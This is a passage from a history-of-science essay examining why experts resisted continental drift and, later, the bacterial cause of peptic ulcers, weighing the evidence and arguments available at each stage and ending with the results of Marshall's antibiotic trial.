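Geologists who rejected drift still had to explain the fossils, and did so in two main ways. Many Europeans believed that the Earth was shrinking as it cooled, and its surface wrinkling into mountains like the skin of a drying apple. They thought large pieces of continent had collapsed to form the oceans, separating related animals and plants. Most Americans believed that the continents and ocean basins were permanent. According to Ocean Science History's *The Origin of Oceans* (2016), they supposed that narrow land bridges and chains of islands had risen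 and sunk between the continents.

The theory that mountains formed as the Earth cooled and shrank already had serious problems. Geologists had found that the Alps consist of stacked sheets of rock, which meant that 600 to 1,200 km of crust had been squeezed into a belt about 150 km wide. The larger figure is about 3% of the Earth's circumference. Rock and iron shrink by roughly 0.00125% for each degree of cooling, so Wegener calculated that the Earth would have had to cool by about 2,400 degrees to produce the most recent mountains alone. Physicists had also discovered that radioactive rocks give off heat, so it was no longer certain that the Earth was cooling at all.

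Wegener's main argument against sunken continents came from *isostasy*, the floating balance of the crust. Continents are made of relatively light rock that floats on denser rock, as ice floats on water. The denser rock is solid but yields very slowly under a load. During the last ice age, the ice pressed the middle of Scandinavia down by at least 250 metres, and the land was still rising by about a metre a century in Wegener's day. Surveyors had also found that the Himalayas pull a plumb line sideways less than their visible bulk should, as one would expect if the light rock extends deep beneath them.

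A floating continent will not sink to the bottom of the sea any more than an iceberg will. It can lie 5 km lower and still float only if it becomes much thinner. With round modern densities of 2.8 for continental rock, 3.3 for the rock beneath and 1.03 for seawater, the calculation is:

thickness lost = 5 km × (3.3 − 1.03) / (3.3 − 2.8) ≈ 23 km

Continental crust is usually 35 to 40 km thick, so more than half of it would have to disappear, and nobody could explain where it might go. Raising a continent from the sea floor is just as difficult. It would also displace so much water that the sea would flood the lands the bridge was supposed to join.

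Wegener supported this with a statistical argument. Nearly 60% of the Earth's surface lies either between sea level and one kilometre above it or between four and five kilometres below it. If the ocean floors were continents that had subsided, he reasoned, heights should cluster around one average level, about 2.3 km below the sea. The two separate clusters suggest two kinds of rock. He was right about that, but he wrongly thought the continents were separate slabs that moved through the material of the ocean floor.

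So Wegener published a specific fault in his opponents' view about fifty years before his vindication, and anyone who knew the gravity measurements could check it. He also limited his objection, accepting that land bridges had sunk in shallow seas such as the Bering Strait, where the crust needed to move only a little.

But the fault damaged only one of the two rival accounts. Bailey Willis, an American who believed in permanent oceans, had used the same physics against sunken continents before Wegener did. In 1932 Willis and the palaeontologist Charles Schuchert proposed narrow "isthmian links" of heavy volcanic rock, like parts of Panama, that could sink more easily than a continent. These links could explain some of the shared fossils but were much less help with the ice. They were also rather convenient, because geologists could propose a vanished isthmus wherever the fossils required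 one.

### The missing force

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist at Cambridge, made the most damaging objection in his book *The Earth* (1924). Wegener had suggested that the Earth's rotation pushes continents towards the equator and that tidal forces drag them west. The historian Naomi Oreskes explains in *Drift Mechanisms in the 1920s* why Wegener wanted these directions. The Andes and the Rockies stand on the western edges of their continents, and the Alps and the Himalayas on the side facing the equator. Mountains would form in these places if a moving continent crumpled at its front edge.

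Jeffreys showed that neither of Wegener's proposed forces was nearly strong enough to move continents. The push towards the equator amounts to a few millionths of a continent's weight. A tidal force able to move continents would have stopped the Earth's rotation within a few years. Another problem was that Wegener's theory required the ocean floor to be soft enough for a continent to plough through it, yet hard enough to crumple the continent's front edge into mountains.

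All of this was correct. Geophysicists no longer think that either force drives the continents, and the continents do not plough through the ocean floor. But Jeffreys also concluded that large movements were impossible, which assumed that the rock below was too strong to flow under a small force, however long the force lasted. Wegener could point to Scandinavia, where the deep rock evidently did flow under the weight of an ice sheet. But an ice sheet presses far harder than either of his forces, so the example did not refute Jeffreys and showed only that the strength of the deep rock was an open question.

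### Greenland's longitude

Wegener also believed that astronomers could measure drift directly. In the first edition of his book, he called the distance between Europe and North America the crucial test. By 1920 the measurements had not confirmed any change, as he admitted in his preface. He then announced that Greenland had confirmed drift all the more brilliantly.

The evidence came from Sabine Island off East Greenland, where expeditions had measured the longitude in 1823, 1870 and 1906. The Manchester Guardian's *Wegener Theory* (1934) reported that Wegener derived a westward drift of about 30 metres a year from these figures. After Wegener died in Greenland in 1930, his brother asked the Norwegian government to remeasure the position, and Hans Jelstrup did so in 1932 with radio time signals. Jelstrup found an apparent shift of 615 metres since 1870 and, allowing for errors, counted 250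 metres of it as real. Satellite measurements now show that Greenland and Europe are separating by roughly 2 cm a year.

| Estimate | Metres per year | Multiple of the modern rate |
|---|---|---|
| Wegener, from measurements up to 1906 | about 30 | 1,500 |
| Jelstrup, apparent shift 1870–1932 | 10 | 500 |
| Jelstrup, shift he counted as real | 4 | 200 |
| Modern measurement | 0.02 | 1 |

Greenland had actually moved a little over one metre in 62 years. Jelstrup estimated the uncertainty of his own measurement alone at about 22 metres, so nearly all of the measured shift was error, mostly in the older observations. Trefil makes the same criticism of the earlier comparison, in which the error was larger than the claimed movement.

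The case shows that evidence for a true theory can be worthless even when an independent surveyor gathers it with the best instruments of the day and is convinced that it confirms the theory. The newspaper even found that the surveyor's rate agreed with the geology. At 4 metres a year, Greenland would have needed 800,000 years to reach its present distance from Europe, which roughly matched Wegener's belief that the two had separated in the ice age. They began to separate more than 50 million years ago, so the rate and Wegener's date were both badly wrong and agreed only by chance.

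### The New York symposium

On 15 November 1926 the American Association of Petroleum Geologists held a discussion of drift in New York. Popular histories present it as the day American geologists condemned Wegener. Robert Newman argues in *American Intransigence* that historians have exaggerated its importance, because Americans had discussed drift at length before 1926 and the papers against it were not good enough to justify rejecting every form of the idea. The book that followed, *Theory of continental drift* (1928), was hardly one-sided. Its fourteen contributors included Willis and Chamberlin, as well as van Waterschoot van der Gracht, who organised the discussion and favoured drift, and Wegener, who contributed two notes.

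One specific criticism was that the continents fit together poorly. Schuchert (1928), in *The Hypothesis of Continental Displacement*, tried to fit the Americas against Europe and Africa and found discrepancies of up to 1,500 miles. When he joined Newfoundland to Ireland and eastern Brazil to West Africa, a gap of 1,200 miles opened between Central and South America. In 1965 Edward Bullard and two colleagues at Cambridge repeated the exercise by computer, using a line on the steep slope below the continental shelf, and found typical misfits of only 30 to 90 km. Schuchert had greatly underestimated how good the match was. He was right that Central America did not fit, however, and Bullard's group had to leave it out because much of it reached its present position later.

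Other critics attacked Wegener's method. INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift* quotes Edward Berry, who accused him of starting with an idea, searching the literature for support and ignoring most of the facts against it. Philip Lake had already called much of the evidence superficial in 1922, though he thought Wegener a skilful advocate. The seismologist Harry Fielding Reid complained that many people had tried to deduce the Earth's features from a hypothesis and all had failed.

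Berry had a point, as Wegener's treatment of the longitude test clearly shows. Wegener was as confident in the very bad evidence from Greenland as in the very good evidence from the ice. But a biased search can still turn up true facts, and Berry's description of Wegener does not explain why glaciers had once covered India. The complaint was a reason to check Wegener's evidence item by item, as du Toit was doing, rather than discard it all.

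### Whether a claim needs a mechanism

In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), Oreskes argues against the usual textbook explanation that geologists rejected drift because nobody knew what could cause it. One of her reasons is that geologists had accepted other things without knowing their cause. By the 1870s most of them believed that ice had once covered much of Europe, although scientists did not agree on what causes ice ages until about a century later. They also accepted that great sheets of rock in the Alps had slid for tens of kilometres, although nobody could explain how such thin sheets could move that far without breaking up.

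In 1929 Wegener defended drift against the objection that it had no known cause. He said that astronomers had found the laws of planetary motion by observation before Newton explained them, and that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Alfred L. Wegener Quotes*). The rival theory of sinking land bridges had no mechanism either. A geologist who rejected drift for lack of a cause, but accepted that a continent had dropped five kilometres to the sea floor, was applying his standard to only one of the two theories.

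A defender of the critics can reply that drift was in a worse position than the ice ages, because Jeffreys had calculated that Wegener's forces were too weak to move continents, while nobody had calculated that ice sheets were impossible. The popular phrase "no mechanism" conflates this objection with a different one, that the cause of drift was unknown. An unknown cause counts against a theory only if one would expect to know the cause already, and in the 1920s scientists knew very little about the Earth's deep interior. A proof that a proposed cause is too weak is much stronger evidence, but only against that particular cause.

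By 1928 Arthur Holmes, a British geologist who had pioneered the use of radioactivity to date rocks, had offered another possible cause of drift. He proposed that heat from radioactive decay keeps the solid rock beneath the crust slowly circulating. Hot rock rises under a continent, spreads sideways and pulls the continent apart, while cooler rock sinks elsewhere. The continents ride on the moving rock, so they don't have to push through anything. Jeffreys's calculations about tides and rotation do not apply to such currents, although his belief in a strong interior was still an objection to them.

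Holmes convinced few people and did not claim to have proved anything. In his 1944 textbook, he wrote that ideas invented to fit the requirements have no scientific value until independent evidence supports them. His caution was fair, since nobody could observe the currents. Even so, after 1928 critics could no longer say that no conceivable force could move the continents.

The lack of a mechanism therefore explains part of the early doubt, especially among physicists. It does not explain why so few geologists became more favourable after Holmes proposed one, or why so many changed their minds in the 1960s. Nearly everyone accepted the movement then, although scientists still disagreed about what drives the plates. It was reasonable to ask Wegener for a cause and to trust him less when he offered a bad one. But requiring a known cause before accepting drift would have been inconsistent,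 because geologists had accepted the ice ages without one.

### Explanations of the resistance

Wegener thought that the experts went wrong because each discipline considered only its own evidence. In 1929 he observed that biology and geophysics had led people to "totally opposing conclusions" about the Earth's past. Biologists knew that land had connected the continents, and geophysicists knew that this connecting land could not have sunk. Both were right, and horizontal movement of the continents explained how. He complained that scientists still did not understand that only the combined evidence of all the earth sciences could settle the matter.

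This explanation of the experts' error was given at the time, and it is better than an appeal to vanity or dogma because a reader could check it by opening a palaeontologist's book on sunken continents and seeing whether it dealt with isostasy. In 1920 Wegener also pointed out smaller errors of the same sort. The Austrian geologist Carl Diener had objected that moving North America back towards Europe would tear it away from Asia at the Bering Strait. Wegener replied that Diener had been misled by a flat map, and that on a globe North America rotates around a point near Alaska.

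The explanation fits those who believed in sunken continents well, but it fits Jeffreys badly, because his objection did not depend on ignoring fossils. Schuchert was a palaeontologist who knew about isostasy and still preferred to look for a bridge that could sink. The advice to combine all the evidence also leaves open how much weight to give a fossil against a calculation.

Oreskes attributes American geologists' rejection of drift to their views on how science should proceed. They distrusted grand theories and wanted researchers to collect observations patiently while keeping several hypotheses in play. Wegener announced his conclusion first and then assembled facts in its favour, which Berry and Reid strongly objected to. But Oreskes also shows that Americans were not simply hostile to new ideas. In 1921 Reginald Daly complained of a "bankruptcy in decent theories of mountain-building",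 and in 1926 Chester Longwell thought that drift promised to solve some troublesome puzzles. In 1944, though still unconvinced, Longwell wrote that it would be foolhardy to reject any concept that might be a key to such problems.

Oreskes's second explanation is that a particular model of isostasy also held many Americans back from accepting continental drift, according to Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, a review of her book. In the version named after George Airy, mountains stand high because their light rock is thick and reaches far down, like the hidden part of an iceberg. In John Henry Pratt's version, all columns of crust reach the same depth, and mountains stand high because their rock is less dense. American surveyors used Pratt's version, which made their calculations easier and gave excellent results. If Pratt's version was literally true, squeezing the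 crust together would not by itself make a lasting mountain range, because thicker crust would no longer balance its surroundings. This counted against Wegener's account of the Andes and the Alps.

The surveyors had treated a convenient assumption as a fact about the Earth. Geophysicists knew in the 1920s that Airy's version of isostasy could explain the gravity measurements about as well as Pratt's, so they could have recognized the mistake at the time. It is much less clear that they would have singled it out, because Pratt's version worked so well in practice. The mistake also cannot explain why geologists in Britain or Germany who did not rely on the American surveys doubted continental drift.

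Geologists also tended to judge drift by the rocks they knew best. *The Continental Drift Controversy* (Frankel 2011) devotes much of its history to this tendency, called regionalism. The Canadian geophysicist Tuzo Wilson remembered that all the geologists he met in South Africa in 1950 were followers of Wegener and du Toit and were anxious to correct him, but he did not accept drift for another nine years. South Africans worked every day among the glacial deposits and fossils that drift explained best, which most North Americans had never seen.

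Someone who has examined the rocks has better evidence than someone who has only read about them, so regional experience is not quite a bias. The mistake was to treat the local rocks as a fair sample of the world, which supporters of drift could do too. The philosopher Miriam Solomon, who thinks Wegener's arguments deserve "both sympathy and criticism", goes further, arguing that factors such as pride and attachment to old beliefs influence how scientists change their minds even when they reach the truth. Oreskes objects in *The devil is in the (historical) details* (2008) that arguably no theory, including plate tectonics, has ever met Solomon's standard for a proper consensus.

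These accounts are more useful than the phrase "American chauvinism and recalcitrance", which Pellegrini (2019) quotes from Newman. Chauvinism would explain the rejection of a false European theory equally well.

Wilson offered a simpler reason in 1982, which was that geologists had studied only the quarter of the Earth's surface not covered by water or ice. He wrote this in a memoir, when everyone already knew that the answer had been on the ocean floor. But Wegener had noticed the same gap in 1920, when he wrote that the nature of the ocean floor would be easy to settle if someone could bring up samples of its bedrock. Both sides could have known that most of the relevant evidence was missing, and this should have made them less confident.

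### Magnetic evidence, 1954 to 1968

The first new evidence came from magnetism on land. When lava cools, its magnetic minerals preserve the direction of the Earth's field. The field is horizontal at the equator and vertical at the poles, and if it behaves on average like that of a bar magnet along the Earth's axis, its angle gives the latitude at which the rock formed:

tan(angle below horizontal) = 2 × tan(latitude)

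A lava whose magnetism dips at 49 degrees formed at a latitude of about 30 degrees, wherever it is today. In the 1950s British groups under Patrick Blackett and Keith Runcorn found old rocks with the wrong angle for their present position, and Indian rocks that had apparently formed far to the south. The continents could have moved, or the whole Earth could have shifted relative to its poles. To distinguish between these possibilities, Runcorn compared the path of the pole calculated from European rocks with the path calculated from North American rocks. The two had much the same shape but lay about 30 degrees of longitude apart, and they roughly matched when the continents were reconstructed with the Atlantic closed. Runcorn had rejected drift until then, but changed his mind in 1956.

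Most geologists did not follow him. Old rocks can acquire new magnetism, and nobody could be certain that the ancient field had only two poles. Allan Cox and Richard Doell, two leading American specialists, reviewed the results in 1960 and thought that a rapidly changing field might explain many of them better than drift.

Meanwhile, oceanographers mapping the ocean floor found a chain of ridges that runs through all the oceans, with unusually high heat flow along the crest. They also found much less sediment than expected if the sea floor were as old as the continents. In a paper circulated in 1960 and published in 1962, Harry Hess of Princeton proposed that hot rock rises at the ridges and forms new sea floor, which moves outwards and eventually sinks at the deep trenches. He called the paper "geopoetry". His idea resembled Holmes's, and it also avoided the problem of how continents could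 plough through the sea floor, since the two move together.

In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews at Cambridge saw how to test whether new sea floor forms at ridges and spreads in both directions. The Earth's magnetic field reverses from time to time, and when it is reversed, a compass needle would point south. If the sea floor spreads, it should record each reversal as a pair of magnetic stripes, one on each side of the ridge, and the two sides should mirror each other. Lawrence Morley in Canada had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper. The early data were too patchy to decide the question, and the dates of the reversals were still uncertain.

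Both problems had been solved by 1966. Cox, Doell and others had dated the reversals from lava flows on land, without using sea-floor data. A survey across a ridge in the South Pacific then showed that the stripes on one side were a nearly perfect mirror image of those on the other. Their widths matched the dated reversals if the sea floor had moved away from the ridge at a steady 4.5 cm a year on each side. At that speed, sea floor from the last reversal, then dated to about 700,000 years ago, should lie about 31 km from the crest (0.045 m × 700,000). Cores of deep-sea mud recorded the same sequence of reversals from top to bottom. Without sea-floor spreading, the agreement between lavas on land, mud on the sea floor and stripes beside a ridge would be very hard to explain.

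Wilson, by then a convert to drift, proposed another test in 1965. Long fractures offset the mid-ocean ridges in many places. If the fractures had torn an old ridge apart, the ground on either side should slip in one direction during an earthquake. If new seafloor was spreading from both pieces of the ridge, it should slip in the opposite direction. In 1967 Lynn Sykes used earthquake records to show that the slip matched spreading, as Wilson had predicted. By 1968 geophysicists had described the Earth's surface as a small number of rigid plates and calculated how they move, and most earth scientists accepted the result.

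This vindicated Wegener's main claim, that the continents were once together and have moved thousands of kilometres apart, though the evidence was independent of his work. He was wrong about the forces that moved the continents, the rate at which Greenland was drifting, and the continents being floating slabs. A consensus formed despite the opposition of the eminent Jeffreys, who lived until 1989 and never accepted drift. Physics Today's *Plate tectonics holds lessons for today's debates about human-induced climate change* reports that Oreskes mentions him in an essay on scientific consensus, which she says emerges when experts judge that the evidence is sufficient.

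### Doubt in 1926 and in 1960

In 1926 it was reasonable to doubt drift. Wegener's proposed forces were far too weak, his direct measurement was unreliable, and supporters had no evidence from the sea floor. But the alternatives also had serious problems. A shrinking Earth could not account for the Alps, continents could not sink, and nobody who kept the continents in place could convincingly explain the southern ice. A careful, impartial reader would have left the question open and asked for more work on the southern continents, much as Longwell and the Carnegie Institution did. Trefil is too generous when he says that scientists of the 1930s and 1940s were quite right to reject the theory. They were right not to accept it, but Willis went much further when he called it a fairytale in 1944.

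By 1960 magnetic directions in rocks had changed the balance of evidence. They did not depend on fossils, coastlines or Wegener's judgement, and they showed movements roughly like those he had described. Fano and Macchia's *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener's Continental Drift in the Thirties* says that little more than half a century ago only a few scientists thought drift worth attention, even as a working hypothesis. By 1960 that dismissal was hard to defend. A specialist such as Cox had good reason to remain unsure, because the magnetic method still had real weaknesses. Geologists who had not looked at the new results had no such reason, and they far outnumbered the specialists in rock magnetism.

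## Bacteria and stomach ulcers, 1940 to 1994

By 1940 doctors had the microscopes, stomach tissue and stains they needed to find out whether bacteria live in the human stomach, whereas nobody could settle the question of continental drift until ships had surveyed the sea floor. Yet in 1980 most doctors still believed that the stomach was sterile and that excess acid caused peptic ulcers. These ulcers, which affect up to a tenth of the population, are sores in the lining of the stomach (gastric ulcers) or of the duodenum, the first part of the small intestine (duodenal ulcers).

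Barry Marshall drank an infectious broth but never got an ulcer from it, contrary to the title of Weintraub (2010), *The Doctor Who Drank Infectious Broth, Gave Himself an Ulcer*. Two other parts of the familiar story are also doubtful. One is that a single flawed study in 1954 convinced the medical profession that no bacteria live in the stomach. The other is that thirty years later Marshall had to make himself ill before anyone would listen to him, which fits Weintraub's description of a medical elite that was wrong "and didn't want to hear otherwise".

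### The evidence for acid

The acid theory had evidence behind it. "No acid, no ulcer" was a medical saying by 1910. Lester Dragstedt, an American surgeon, later showed that very acid stomach contents could cause ulcers by themselves. In 1943 he and a colleague introduced *vagotomy*, an operation that cuts the nerve controlling acid secretion, and it remained the most reliable treatment until the late 1970s. Drugs that reduce acid, such as cimetidine (Tagamet) and ranitidine (Zantac), then made most of this surgery unnecessary. Kimball Atwood, a doctor, reports in Science-Based Medicine's *H. pylori, Plausibility, and Greek Tragedy* that acid-reducing treatment healed more than 90% of ulcers, against about 30% for a placebo.

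The ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment. These relapses were consistent with the acid theory, since a diabetic's blood sugar also rises again when he stops taking insulin. But nobody knew why some people produced too much acid, and doctors could only suggest heredity or stress. The healing rate was also weaker evidence for the theory than it seemed, because a sore in the stomach should heal faster without acid on it, whatever caused the sore.

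Many doctors did not think acid was the only cause of ulcers. In 1950 the American authors Sullivan and McKell proposed that an ulcer forms when the harmful factors together outweigh the patient's resistance. They counted personality, emotional upsets and heredity among these factors, but not bacteria.

Doctors believed the stomach was sterile because the same acid kills most of the bacteria that people swallow. Martin Blaser, an American specialist in infectious diseases, recalled that most physicians thought any bacteria in a normal stomach were only passing through. They did not know that one species burrows beneath the layer of mucus on the stomach wall and protects itself with urease, an enzyme that turns urea in the stomach's juices into ammonia, which neutralises acid.

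Published research already contained clues, however. Since the 1890s, pathologists had seen spiral bacteria in the stomachs of animals and sometimes of humans. In 1924 researchers found large amounts of urease in dogs' stomachs but assumed the stomach made it. In the late 1950s Charles Lieber and a colleague found that an antibiotic stopped human stomachs from turning urea into ammonia, which suggested bacteria were doing it. They were studying liver disease, and ulcer specialists took little notice. As with continental drift, people in different fields each had part of the evidence.

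### Was Palmer's study the turning point?

In 1954, Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published a study of stomach lining samples he had taken from 1,180 people with a suction instrument. About a fifth of these people were healthy, and the rest had digestive complaints. He found no bacteria in any of the samples. In a 2002 chapter, Marshall and his co-authors claimed that Palmer's verdict left research on stomach bacteria "frozen in ice". *Helicobacter pylori Infection*, a 2023 medical review, gives the same account, and the philosopher Kevin Zollman used it to illustrate how a widely shared result can mislead a whole field.

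If Palmer ended research on the bacterial hypothesis, researchers should have been working on it before 1954. To check whether they were, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language papers from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcer. They analysed the 162 relevant papers they could obtain, using a computer to find words containing "bacter" or "spiroch" (for spirochaetes, a group of spiral bacteria) and then reading each match in context.

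Only four of the 162 papers (2.5%) mentioned bacteria as a possible cause of ulcers. Three of these only listed bacteria among other causes, and the fourth, by Barber and Franklin in 1946, looked for bacteria in ulcer patients during operations. The word "acid" appeared in 145 papers (90%). This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since almost any paper about the stomach will mention acid, whatever its author thinks about ulcers, but four papers is a very low count by itself.

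The study covers only English-language papers, and most of those it found were American. PubMed had indexed many papers automatically, so the search may have missed some that discussed bacteria. Too little citation data survives from the period to show how many people relied on Palmer. Because the search starts in 1943, it also cannot show when researchers lost interest in bacteria or whether many had ever been interested.

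It also cannot show that Palmer's paper had no effect. Researchers sometimes return to a neglected hypothesis, and a negative result from 1,180 people was a good reason not to return to this one. A wider PubMed search gives a rough check. Radomski and colleagues found ten papers from 1943 to 1953 that mentioned both peptic ulcer and bacteria, out of 2,579 on peptic ulcer, and 13 out of 3,251 from 1954 to 1964. The share was 0.4% in both periods, with no sign of a collapse after Palmer. But most of the first ten were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst, so the numbers are too small to show much more.

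Radomski and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the decline. Early in the century an American called Turck had blamed ulcers on a gut bacterium, but others could not reproduce his results. Edward Rosenow then blamed streptococci, which he thought travelled through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils, and he recommended removing these. Other researchers could not reproduce his results either, and it became clear that people with such infections could be healthy. By 1940 his theory had lost its support.

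These failures were good evidence against Turck's and Rosenow's bacteria, but little evidence against a species that nobody had tested. Harold Jeffreys had made a similar mistake when he ruled out continental drift itself along with the two forces Wegener had proposed to explain it.

Meanwhile, other explanations seemed more promising. The psychoanalyst Franz Alexander proposed in 1934 that suppressed wishes, such as a desire to be fed, could lead to ulcers, and British doctors described an "ulcer type" of person. During the Second World War, so many soldiers fell ill that doctors spoke of a "war ulcer", which seemed to confirm that stress caused ulcers. Vagotomy and other treatments aimed at acid also helped patients, and no treatment based on bacteria could match them.

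### The wrong stain

Palmer's result was badly wrong, even if his study was not the turning point. At least half the population probably carried the bacterium in the early 1950s, so he should have found it in hundreds of people. The usual explanation for why he missed it is the stain he used.

A slice of stomach tissue thin enough for a microscope is nearly transparent, so a pathologist dyes it. Palmer used the standard combination, haematoxylin and eosin, which colours cell nuclei blue and most other things pink. This stain shows the structure of the stomach lining well, but small spiral bacteria are easy to miss against the mucus. A silver stain deposits metal on the bacteria and turns them black. Pathologists already used silver to look for the spiral bacterium that causes syphilis.

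In 1940 Stone Freedberg and Louis Barron had found spiral bacteria in about 40% of the stomach specimens they examined from surgical patients. They stressed that detecting the bacteria required a silver stain and that haematoxylin and eosin was unsuitable. When they presented their findings, some audience members recalled patients whose ulcers had disappeared while they were taking metals such as bismuth for syphilis. Palmer cited Freedberg and Barron's paper.

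At the 40% rate Freedberg and Barron reported, Palmer should have found bacteria in about 472 of his 1,180 subjects. He found none. Chance cannot explain so large a difference, so either the patients or the methods must have been very different. The patients did differ, since Freedberg and Barron's had needed part of their stomach removed. Such people are usually very ill, and bacteria might settle in a stomach that disease has already damaged. But four-fifths of Palmer's subjects also had complaints, and one would expect at least a few of them to have the bacteria too.

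A reader in 1954 could have distinguished the unsuitable stain from the study's harmless defects, because Freedberg and Barron had warned about this method and Palmer's references led to their warning. Staining some of Palmer's samples again with silver would have been an easy check. Nobody seems to have noticed the problem, which Radomski and colleagues take as a further sign that few people were still working on the hypothesis.

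The stain may not be the whole explanation, though. Robin Warren, the pathologist who found the bacteria again in 1979, noticed them before he ordered a silver stain. Palmer may also have used too little magnification, or dismissed what he saw as contamination.

Most of the experts had lost interest in bacteria before Palmer published, so the fault in his stain explains less of their error than the familiar story suggests. It does explain how a large study that could have corrected them confirmed their view instead.

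### Belief and pursuit

Someone who thought in 1955 that bacteria probably did not cause ulcers could still have thought the idea worth investigating. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, argue that it was, even after Palmer's result. The hypothesis still offered things to study, and its supporters could have answered each of the main objections with the methods of the time. For example, they could have answered Palmer by citing Freedberg and Barron's silver stain. Šešelja and Straßer also argue that neither the acidity of the stomach nor the success of acid research justified dropping the hypothesis.

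This is a modest claim and a convincing one. It doesn't require most ulcer researchers to have changed their minds, only that a few laboratories should have kept looking. But it is hard to say how much sooner they would have succeeded. Atwood points out that doctors could not easily take samples from living patients until flexible fibre-optic endoscopes became common in the 1970s, and that nobody grew a bacterium of this family in the laboratory until 1968, when researchers cultured one from mice. Without a culture, a researcher in the 1950s might have shown that the bacteria were present in many stomachs, but he would have struggled to identify them or to find out which drugs kill them. (John Lykoudis, a Greek doctor who treated ulcers with antibiotics from 1958, could never say which bacterium he was treating.)

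In England in 1975, Howard Steer and Duncan Colin-Jones saw spiral bacteria in 80% of their gastric ulcer specimens, but when they tried to grow the bacteria, they got a different one, probably a contaminant.

### Warren and Marshall in Perth

In 1979, at the Royal Perth Hospital in Australia, Warren saw spiral bacteria on a sample from a man with *gastritis*, an inflammation of the stomach lining. According to *Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997), he first noticed them at a magnification of 250, looked again at 1,000 and then ordered a silver stain, which revealed large numbers of them. Over the next two years he found the bacteria in many other samples. The stomach cells next to the bacteria were damaged, while those further away were not.

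Marshall, a trainee doctor who needed a research project, joined him in 1981. They treated one gastritis patient with an antibiotic, and his pain and inflammation cleared up. They also tried to culture the bacteria, without success. The laboratory staff threw away each culture after 48 hours. This rule made sense for throat samples, in which other bacteria have usually taken over by then, but the stomach bacterium grows slowly. Over the Easter weekend of 1982, the staff left a culture, the 35th by Atwood's count, in the incubator for five days, and small transparent colonies appeared. The species was later named *Helicobacter pylori*.

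The culture came from one of 100 patients in a study that Marshall designed to find out which illnesses were associated with the bacterium. All were having an endoscopy, in which a doctor looks at the stomach through a flexible tube. Different departments recorded the condition of the stomach and the presence of bacteria, and nobody saw the combined results until a statistician had collected them. All 13 patients with duodenal ulcers had the bacterium, as did 77% of those with gastric ulcers, but so did 50% of those whose stomachs looked normal.

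How strong the 13 cases are as evidence depends on how common the bacterium is in people without ulcers. If half of them carry it, the chance that 13 unrelated patients would all have it is 0.5¹³, or about 1 in 8,000. But some surveys of other populations found it in more than 80% of people. At 80%, the chance is 0.8¹³, or about 1 in 18. The Lasker Foundation, an American organisation that gives prizes for medical research, quotes the gastroenterologist Thomas Lamont, who was sceptical at first because the bacterium was so common in people without ulcers. He says that if he had found an organism in 84% of his ulcer patients and also in most people without ulcers, he would have moved on to something else.

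Even a firm association would not have shown whether the bacteria or the disease came first, since bacteria might grow well in diseased stomachs. Marshall and Warren had some evidence against this, because the bacteria did not cluster at the edges of gastric ulcers. But in 1984 they admitted in *The Lancet*, a leading British medical journal, that a study of this kind could not prove cause and effect. They called a causal link with ulcers probable, though Marshall had been sure of it since 1983.

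### The reception

In January 1983 Marshall submitted a summary of the results to the Australian Gastroenterology Society. The society rejected it, though it accepted 59 of the 67 submissions for its meeting. Marshall recalled that the reviewers had ranked his among the worst of the year and that the organisers would not let him show a poster either. When Blaser heard Marshall speak later that year, he thought it was "the most preposterous thing I'd ever heard".

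Microbiologists were more welcoming. In the same year as the talk that Blaser heard so sceptically, Marshall's results interested researchers from several countries at a workshop in Brussels on *Campylobacter*, a group of gut bacteria that the new species resembled. These researchers looked for the organism in their own patients and soon found it. *The Lancet* printed letters from Warren and Marshall in 1983 and published their full study the next year despite unfavourable referees' reports.

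Experts quickly abandoned the belief in a sterile stomach once other laboratories could stain and grow the bacterium, but they took much longer to accept that it caused ulcers. *Ulcers and Bacteria I* (Thagard, 1997) treats the early rejection as a reasonable response to what most gastroenterologists knew in 1983. The claim contradicted both the acid theory and the belief that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and few people had seen the organism. Contaminated samples were a simpler explanation. Warren and his critics disagreed partly because he had watched the pattern of damage under the microscope for years, which gave him good reason to rule out contamination.

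### What Marshall's experiment on himself proved

Microbiologists traditionally use *Koch's postulates* to test whether a microbe causes a disease. A researcher must find the microbe in every case of the disease, isolate it in a pure culture, and then cause the disease by giving that culture to a healthy animal. Marshall had a culture, but the bacterium did not grow in guinea pigs, rabbits or mice. He also tried piglets, but they became too big for the endoscope.

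In July 1984 Barry Marshall had a colleague check by endoscopy that his stomach was healthy, and then drank a culture of the bacteria. About a week later he was vomiting and had foul breath. On the tenth day a second endoscopy showed that the bacteria had settled in his stomach and that he had gastritis. He took an antibiotic on the fourteenth day. Accounts differ on whether the antibiotic cured him or he was already getting better.

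The experiment was good evidence that the bacterium can infect and inflame a healthy stomach, which made it harder to argue that the bacterium settles only in stomachs that are already diseased. But it involved only one person, who knew what he had swallowed, and it provided no direct evidence about ulcers because he did not develop one. That was to be expected, since most people who carry the bacterium never do. Lamont calls the experiment "the turning point", which is too generous if he means the question of ulcers.

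In 1995 the Australian doctor John Graham could still object that nobody had met Koch's third condition for ulcers, which requires showing that the microbe causes the disease when given to a healthy host. Thagard replies that doctors accept bacterial causes for leprosy and typhoid fever although no animal develops quite the human illness. Another way to test whether a microbe causes a disease is to remove the microbe and see whether the disease goes away and stays away.

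### Curing ulcers with antibiotics

Marshall had read that ulcers came back less often after treatment with bismuth, a metal long used in stomach remedies such as Pepto-Bismol. He found that a bismuth drug inhibited the bacterium in the laboratory. If bacteria caused ulcers, this would explain the lower relapse rate.

Between 1985 and 1987 he, Warren and seven colleagues tested the idea on 100 patients who had both a duodenal ulcer and the infection. They randomly assigned each patient to cimetidine or bismuth, and also to the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo, making four groups. Treatment lasted eight weeks. Neither the patients nor the doctors treating them learned whether tests had found bacteria. Bismuth with tinidazole worked best, clearing the infection in 20 of 27 patients. The table combines the results published in 1988 with a later follow-up.

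| Result | Still infected | Infection cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Ulcer healed after 10 weeks | 61% | 92% |
| Ulcer came back within 12 months | 84% | 21% |
| Active ulcer after about seven years | 20% | 3% |

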